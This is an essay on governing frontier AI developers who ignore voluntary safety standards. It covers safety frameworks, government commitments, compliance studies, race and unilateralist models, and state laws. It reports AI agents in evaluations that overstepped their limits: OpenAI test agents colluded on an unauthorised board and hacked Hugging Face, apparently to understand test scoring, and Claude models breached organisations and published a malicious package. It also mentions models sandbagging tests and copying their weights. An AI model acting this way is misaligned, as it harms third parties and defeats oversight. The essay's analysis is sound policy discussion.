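# Governing AI Developers Who Do Not Follow Voluntary Safety Standards

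## Voluntary safety standards and what they ask of developers

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and they mostly decide for themselves how carefully to do it. Many have published voluntary safety standards, which are rules on how they will test a model before release, which protections they will add, and how they will guard it against theft. Developers choose whether to adopt these standards, and no authority enforces them. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn parts of the standards into law, but much of their content remains voluntary. This is a problem for governments because some developers have never made such commitments and others have withdrawn theirs.

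### Frontier models and the harms people fear from them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The developer runs text, code and images through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it predicts the data slightly better each time. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in this process, a number with more than 25 digits for a frontier model. *The case for targeted regulation*, a late 2024 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that the hardware needed includes hundreds of millions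 of dollars' worth of chips.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, as the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek do. Anyone can then download the model, run it in private and retrain it, including to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is why the standards devote so much space to security.

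These standards mainly address harms that are rarer and much larger than a chatbot's wrong answers. One is help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. By 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had found that several models answered biology and chemistry questions about as well as people with doctorates. Anthropic judged at the time that the practical help a model gave beyond ordinary internet tools was still small but growing rapidly. Cyberattacks are a more immediate worry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits for them, sometimes for under $50 a run. The most contested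 fear is loss of control, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and evades correction, for instance by copying its own weights off the company's servers or by doing badly on a test to hide what it can do.

### How a safety framework works

The most developed kind of voluntary standard is the safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic adopted one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced similar frameworks, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

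Anthropic describes the structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model can do some dangerous thing, then certain protections must be in place. The developer first writes down a threshold, which is an ability that would be unacceptable without more protection. For biological weapons, this might be giving substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a pathogen. Staff and outside experts then test the model against the threshold, using exam-style questions or trials that compare what people can do with and without the model's help. They have to try hard to draw the ability out, because failing to find it doesn't prove that the model lacks it. For the same reason, a sensible developer sets the threshold some way below the point of real danger.

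If the model crosses the threshold, the developer is expected to apply the matching safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft. In the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy, the security goal at this level was that criminals and other non-state groups would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. Other safeguards limit what customers can get from the model by filtering requests and answers and monitoring accounts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a framework needs measurable targets for safeguards as well as for thresholds. A danger threshold is of little use if the matching safeguard is defined only as "appropriate protection".

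The company then releases the model if the safeguards meet their target and holds it back if they don't. Under the strictest policies, a company whose safeguards fall short also stops training more capable models. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, barred the company from going beyond one safety level until its board had approved a definition and tests for the next. A company can also limit who gets access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, to which about 50 organisations had access at first and about 200 from June 2026. The person who decides normally works for the company. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release against the wishes of its executives.

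### The main instruments and who signed them

Governments have tried to spread such practices by asking developers to commit to them. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

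The commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul went further, because they amount to a promise to write a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and the number later reached twenty, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese firms, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain what it would do on reaching them, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still published no framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared.

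In the United States, Mythos prompted a narrower arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a scheme for early government access to models. A developer may submit a model for testing, and if officials designate it a "covered frontier model" because of its cyber abilities, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The National Security Agency sets the qualifying level with a classified benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Officials can therefore examine a model under the scheme but have no power to block it.

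It is hard to tell how voluntary this is in practice. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed the detailed framework in August but kept it from the public. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

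The latest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, sees it and the early-access framework as part of the administration's preference for voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Bills in Congress for compulsory audits and shutdown powers have yet to pass. The external auditor is still an advance on 2023, when the White House assigned nobody to check whether companies kept their promises.

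### How far companies keep their promises

Outsiders have done some of that checking, most directly for the 2023 commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. On each indicator, a company scored one if it had itself published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The average score across all sixteen companies was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. On the protection of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

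A zero here can mean that a company did not act or that it did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and security teams have good reasons to keep their defences private. Some signatories also barely develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. The 53% figure therefore does not measure the share of promises kept.

The share that an outsider could confirm is closer to 53%. Readers also cannot tell from the scores whether the companies would have done the same things without promising anything.

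Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the text of twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. The criteria are strict for a field this young, and the details are more informative than the totals. Companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about decisions as serious as pausing development, which often makes it impossible to tell whether they have broken a promise. Seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit.

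The most recent grades come from the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which measures safety practice in general, of which promise-keeping is only one part. Seven independent experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, drawn from public documents and a company survey. They graded companies in six domains against absolute standards, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero.

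| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
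| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported Mistral's objection that the method does not suit a company that develops open models. The grades also call for caution because a careful developer could decline to answer the institute's own survey or to endorse a 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and both are indicators. But these are only two of 37 indicators, in a single domain, and they can't account for failing grades on risk assessment and safety frameworks as well.

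The index also records that the four highest-ranked companies in the table, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. In some cases, they did so by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

### The case for voluntary standards, and its limit

Early advocates of responsible scaling policies argued that a company can adopt one without waiting for a legislature, and that once it has said publicly that it will stop unless its security reaches a certain level, its managers have a reason to pay for that security now. Anthropic reports that its policy had this effect internally, as several teams had to hire faster to meet the requirements and safety work entered product plans. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible.

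Voluntary standards also let people find out which rules work before anyone makes them compulsory. Anthropic calls its policy a prototype for regulation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford draws a comparison with early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and regulators later built on them. His example of a rule that went wrong is US environmental review, which can delay clean-energy projects for years. He adds that common practice in an industry can help a court decide whether a company was negligent, so a promise may carry some legal weight even without a statute.

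Publishing a threshold also creates a record that outsiders can debate and hold the company to. Outsiders could see companies retreat from their pause pledges in 2026 only because the companies had written the pledges down.

Critics replied that companies would offer their own frameworks as the template for weak laws, and that the word "responsible" would reassure people without good reason. The advocates took the first point seriously, and would have had significant reservations about voluntary policies if they had expected them to make regulation harder. California and the EU have since written safety frameworks into their rules, which supports the prediction that law would follow. It does not settle whether these rules require more than companies would have offered anyway.

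A second dispute is about the consequences of breaking a voluntary commitment. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter published after the Seoul summit, argued that companies can violate their policies without serious repercussions and that the profit motive will push them to do so. One reader replied that a company that abandons a public commitment looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators, and may face claims of deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. The weakened pause pledges are a fair test of this, and so far they support the newsletter's view. The publicly visible consequences have been a poor grade and some unwelcome coverage, such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

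Neither Anthropic nor the early advocates proposed voluntary standards as a substitute for law. The advocates doubted that every developer would adopt the standards or that anyone would oversee them adequately, and they wanted the public to demand more safety than developers would volunteer. Anthropic observed that other companies had adopted similar plans only "to varying degrees", and that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether any company followed its own. Publishing the plans would not be enough, since a company could declare very weak practices and follow them.

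In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that accountability requires that outsiders can observe what a company does, that some body can make it justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. Rost finds none of these in the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and rates the commitments as failing four of six tests of good governance. These are one analyst's ratings, but Wang and colleagues also had difficulty finding out from the outside what companies had done about their weights. An auditor of the kind the September accord provides for could supply some of that information, but only for the six companies that signed.

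## Which developers the standards miss, and why a few are enough to matter

Voluntary standards apply only to the developers who adopt them, and they protect only against the risks those developers foresee. Other developers don't adopt them for different reasons. A measure that would slow down a hurried start-up would have no effect on a criminal who has downloaded a model, so it helps to sort developers by what they know, what they intend and what they can build.

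### Kinds of developer

| Kind | What it knows | What it intends | What it can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed but mistaken | Tests for the risks, but misjudges a model or a test | To be safe | Frontier models |
| Careless | Has not looked, or discounts what it found | No harm | Anything up to the frontier |
| Malicious | Often understands the danger well | Harm | Little from scratch, much more with someone else's weights |
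| State-backed | May hold secret evidence about rivals | National advantage | Frontier models, if the state pays for the chips |
| Modifier or thief | Often little about the original model's tests | Anything from research to crime | Little of its own, but it inherits the model's abilities |

The rows overlap, since a state-backed laboratory can also be careless. A company can move from one row to another when its managers or finances change.

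Carelessness is hard to prove from outside, and even the failing grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral do not prove it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a clearer case from ecology in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian farmer, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt. He expected that they "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin did not want to hurt anyone, and many other people could have done the same thing.

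Training a frontier model costs too much for most criminals, so a malicious developer is likely to start from someone else's weights. In 2023, a seller on a cybercrime forum offered WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model. Most people who modify open models have harmless reasons. A safety framework binds the company that trained the model but not anyone who later retrains a downloaded or stolen copy.

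A state-backed project can continue for years because of a wrong guess about its rivals. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war came, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

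### Accidents at committed developers

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face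 Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Anthropic then found that its models had done something similar. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the models breached the three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In one evaluation, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

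These two companies had the highest overall grades in the July index, so committing to a standard doesn't prevent accidents. Both were also running the kind of test that safety frameworks call for. A framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would have applied too late, since the damage came from models still being tested. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) draws a similar lesson about the risks of developing and testing models internally. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a different model, might reach the most dangerous cyber level in its framework.

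OpenAI's response is a point in favour of commitment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began to rewrite its safety framework. A developer that cared less might not have investigated, or might have told nobody, so the known incidents are a poor guide to how often similar ones happen elsewhere.

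### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

People who write about AI risk often divide it into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not want, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm on purpose. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to this division for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. To him, "accident" suggests an outcome that nobody could have predicted, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that somebody intended the outcome, though hardly anyone wants to destroy the world.

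Krueger says most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some extra risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves. He calls most of the risk "structural" and compares it to climate change. He expects people to deploy any technology that can cause serious harm to outsiders recklessly unless somebody regulates it.

Several people in the field disagreed under his post. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned a lot of blame. He also wanted a short way to tell newcomers, who tend to assume a villain, that he was worried about systems nobody had meant to be harmful. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was more forgiving than "accident", because a structural problem sounds like nobody's fault, whereas people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still hold Boeing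 responsible. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work any better, since a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else.

Krueger called Shah's observation a good one and explained that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed with that objection and gave the example of a war in which each side uses AI to win and the crossfire kills everyone. This is neither an accident in Byrnes's sense nor obviously misuse.

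I think the argument over connotations matters less than this last point of agreement. A government still has to consider a developer's intent, because a careless developer will often respond to a deadline or a fine, while a malicious one will try to hide. But if Krueger is right about incentives, urging careless developers to be careful will achieve little as long as their rivals profit from hurrying.

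### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Competition isn't even necessary for things to go wrong. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group of people who all want what is best for the world will still take harmful steps too often, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse. Applied to AI developers, the argument has four premises:

1. Several developers can each release a certain kind of model, and one release is enough to bring about most of the consequences.
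2. Each developer releases the model if it judges that the world would be better off.
3. Nobody knows the true value of a release, so each developer relies on an estimate that may be too high or too low.
4. The release would in fact do more harm than good.

The developer with the highest estimate therefore decides the outcome, even if the average of all the estimates is quite accurate. If nine developers hold back and a tenth goes ahead, the caution of the nine makes no difference.

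The mathematics is short. Call the true value of the release V, which is negative here, and let F(x) be the probability that a developer's error is no larger than x. A developer correctly holds back if its error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). With N developers and independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. A single developer then mistakenly takes the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises to about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten, even if all of them are equally biased. The problem is worse when the step can't be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

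Real developers depart from these assumptions in two ways. Their errors are correlated, because they read the same research and run similar tests. This makes a lone optimist less likely and a shared mistake more likely. Developers are also not purely altruistic. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course programme, points out that a developer that cuts corners to deploy first gets all the benefits of deployment but bears only a small part of the added risk to the world. This gives every developer a reason to go ahead in doubtful cases.

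Bostrom and colleagues consider several solutions. Developers can share their evidence, although this takes time, can spread dangerous information, and often fails to produce agreement. Alternatively, each developer can set a higher bar for acting by asking what it should believe if it turns out to be the most optimistic of the group. In one worked example, the estimated value needed to justify acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. This calculation is too demanding for most real decisions.

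The simplest remedy is to agree on who decides. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, though that person might have poor judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggests deferring to existing laws and institutions wherever this would remove the bias if everyone did it. This is an argument for letting public institutions decide whether to release dangerous models. But the same mathematics applies in reverse when any one party can block a good step, so a government that gave five agencies a veto each would approve too little.

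*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the idea of the curse and stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. In the late 1970s, for example, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments had known. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether this was a mistake. I find the objection persuasive against a general habit of waiting for consensus, which would have stopped many good things too. It is weaker for the few kinds of release where one error could kill very many people, because the world might not get a chance to learn from it.

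### What a race does to precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops the assumption of goodwill and models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

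A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer safety precautions.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. These balance when

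s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is then less likely to have won anyway, so a shortcut puts less of its own expected success at risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

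| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every row of the table. The paper's surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' strength also adds danger. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own strength takes risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win, so those risks matter less.

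The finding about numbers has an exception. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is even less likely to come first. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to a little over 1%.

The result about knowledge depends on the kind of race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races, where a small lead gives a much better chance of winning. In less decisive races, knowing about each other helps because many teams discover that they are far apart and compete less. If governments get developers to disclose what their models can do, the disclosure could therefore calm a race or intensify it, depending on how much a small lead improves the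 chance of winning.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the 2013 model assumes that only one team wins and only the winner can cause a disaster, while several companies now sell frontier models at once. I trust the direction of the model's main effects, particularly that enmity always increases the danger. To reduce that danger, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging some of them, and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

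### How a rival can loosen another company's standard

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that repeatedly lower their precautions slightly in response to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down conditions under which a rival's behaviour would affect their own safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its old pledge to pause training if its safety work fell behind its models, as PC Gamer reported. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations:

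- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

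"Highly capable" is a high bar, roughly meaning AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. In other situations, the company no longer promises to pause, though it says it would "strongly consider" it, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

People often summarise the new policy as a promise to pause only with a significant lead. This leaves out the second situation, though the omission may not matter much in practice. If one careless company is close to building a highly capable model, Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise applies. The careless company would have weakened a more careful company's standard without causing an accident.

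Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier, so the pause could leave the world less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason for replacing the old policy, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold because the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

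The weak step is the claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. It depends on how much a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger and how much its presence speeds up the race, and nobody has measured either. The claim also suits a company that earns money by staying at the frontier. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It does admit, however, that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its two situations applies, and says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. A regulator that verified every developer's precautions could supply the evidence that Anthropic's second promise requires.

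In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The Decoder reports a further condition, that overall risk must not increase. These conditions keep OpenAI from copying a careless rival at will, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

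Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. A commentary on the same update, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

A clause of this kind lets a company lower its standards, though it may never do so. The training pause at OpenAI in August 2026 shows that a company can still stop when its own work alarms it, but leaves open what the same company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

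### An invented example with ten developers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a few holdouts can matter. If ten developers each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster over some period, independently of one another, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 89%.

If eight of the ten developers adopt a standard that cuts each one's risk to 1%, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 41%. If the other two adopt it as well, the chance falls to 9.6%.

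Most of the 41% comes from the two holdouts, who by themselves would create a 36% chance of disaster. If a stricter standard cut the other eight developers' risk tenfold, to 0.1% each, the total would fall only to about 37%. If the two holdouts instead adopted the ordinary standard, the total would fall to 9.6%. That is still a very high chance of disaster, so universal adoption is not enough if the standard itself leaves too much risk.

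Real risks would not be independent, since developers use similar methods and may share a blind spot. At the opposite extreme, one hidden flaw causes all the disasters, and a developer with a 1% risk fails only when those with a 20% risk fail too. The chance of a disaster is then 20% at the start, remains 20% after eight developers have adopted the standard, and falls to 1% only when all ten have. These totals are much lower than they would be if the risks were independent, but the holdouts matter even more.

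### Racing through a minefield

A careful developer that hurries may cause the catastrophe it fears, but if it waits, a less careful developer may build extremely powerful AI first. One comparison is to a race through a minefield where any one mine could endanger all the runners. The comparison assumes that such AI could arrive fairly soon, that it might pursue dangerous goals of its own, and that tests may not reveal those goals.

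On this view, a good outcome requires that the cautious developers and governments can together contain the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by limiting the damage. People who argue this way recommend six kinds of action:

- **Alignment:** work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, including by using some systems to check others.
- **Threat assessment:** find out how dangerous systems are and demonstrate it, so that others slow down too.
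- **Avoiding races:** make agreements or merge, within the limits of competition law.
- **Selective information sharing:** spread safety techniques widely, but guard model weights and be careful about publicising impressive new abilities.
- **Global monitoring:** detect dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them, eventually through regulation and treaties.
- **Defensive deployment:** put safe and powerful systems to work quickly, for example to find and repair security holes before attackers use them.

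Market incentives encourage only some of this. A company has commercial reasons to protect its weights from ordinary criminals, but much less reason to pay for security against a foreign intelligence service. Monitoring and stopping other people's projects is work for governments.

The problem with this argument is that any developer can use it to tell itself that its own systems are safer than its rivals' and that going faster is therefore responsible. The unilateralist's curse suggests that the developer most convinced of this will often be the one that has made the largest mistake. Defensive deployment is especially open to abuse, because the company that stands to profit also judges whether its system is safe. That is a reason to have someone who is not competing make the judgment.

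### Whether only the leading developers matter

One could object that stragglers matter less than this suggests. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, and few organisations can pay for the chips to train one. The accidents of 2026 happened at two of the leading companies. If governments made sure those few organisations were careful, perhaps they could ignore the rest.

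Suppose that the two holdouts in the ten-developer example are so far behind that each has only a 2% chance of causing a disaster. With the other eight at 1% each, the chance of at least one disaster is 11%, slightly above the 9.6% under universal adoption. So this reply is correct as long as the holdouts remain far behind.

Developers who trail the leaders may not stay behind for long. AI Safety Fundamentals reports that researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released a language model comparable in size to OpenAI's GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI announced it, and that around six developers had similarly large models within roughly six months after that. These examples are old, and size is an imperfect measure, since some researchers thought the Chinese models performed considerably worse. More recently, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*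 quotes Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". The gap can also disappear altogether if a leader's model weights are published or stolen.

Defenders can still use a lead while it lasts. With a few months' access to a model that finds software flaws, they may be able to fix many of the worst ones. A few months would help much less against a new pathogen, because developing a vaccine and vaccinating people takes longer than updating software.

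The leaders' caution also depends partly on who is behind them. Under Anthropic's policy, the promise to delay no longer applies if a careless company is about to catch up, even if that company never takes the lead. So I would start with the leading developers if I had to choose, but a government that focused only on them would also need to know who was catching up and how carefully they were working.

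## Deciding which developers binding rules should cover

A legislature that wants to bind developers who would never follow safety standards voluntarily must first define which developers its rules cover. To do this, it needs a trigger, a fact about a model or company that brings the rules into force. Lawmakers have mostly considered three: how much compute was used to train the model, how big the company is, and what the model can do in tests.

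| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer, even before training; outsiders through cloud or chip records | Makers of large but unremarkable models | Efficient developers, and most people who modify an existing model |
| Company size | Revenue, or spending on AI research or computing | Accountants and tax authorities | Rich companies whose models are far behind the frontier | Small or new companies, criminals, thieves |
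| Tested capability | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | Skilled testers with access to the model | Makers of models that do well in exams but give little practical help | Developers who don't test, and models that do badly on purpose |

### Compute, company size or capability

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Neither threshold marks a point where models become dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research ties 10^26 FLOP to catastrophic abilities. Supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, chose that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

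Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training a model, so a rule based on compute can apply from the first day of training. This is a major practical advantage over a rule based on test results, which can't apply until there is a model to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than individual models. The rules might apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on computing. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A company that spends enough to be covered can't escape the rules by finding a training method that needs less compute. The rules can also address risks that don't come from any single model, such as careless handling of secret algorithms or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

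Tested capability is the criterion closest to what lawmakers care about, and the White House's voluntary early-access scheme already relies on it. But it has several problems as the basis of a compulsory rule. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A dangerous property is also likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulation should help governments gather evidence before the danger is obvious, which a rule that applies only once danger is clear cannot do.

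If a rule's coverage depends on test results, a careless developer that never tests its model never learns that the rule applies to it. Some other criterion must therefore determine who has to test, and the results can then determine what else the developer must do.

### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of three similar U.S. state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers will offer their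 models in all of them.

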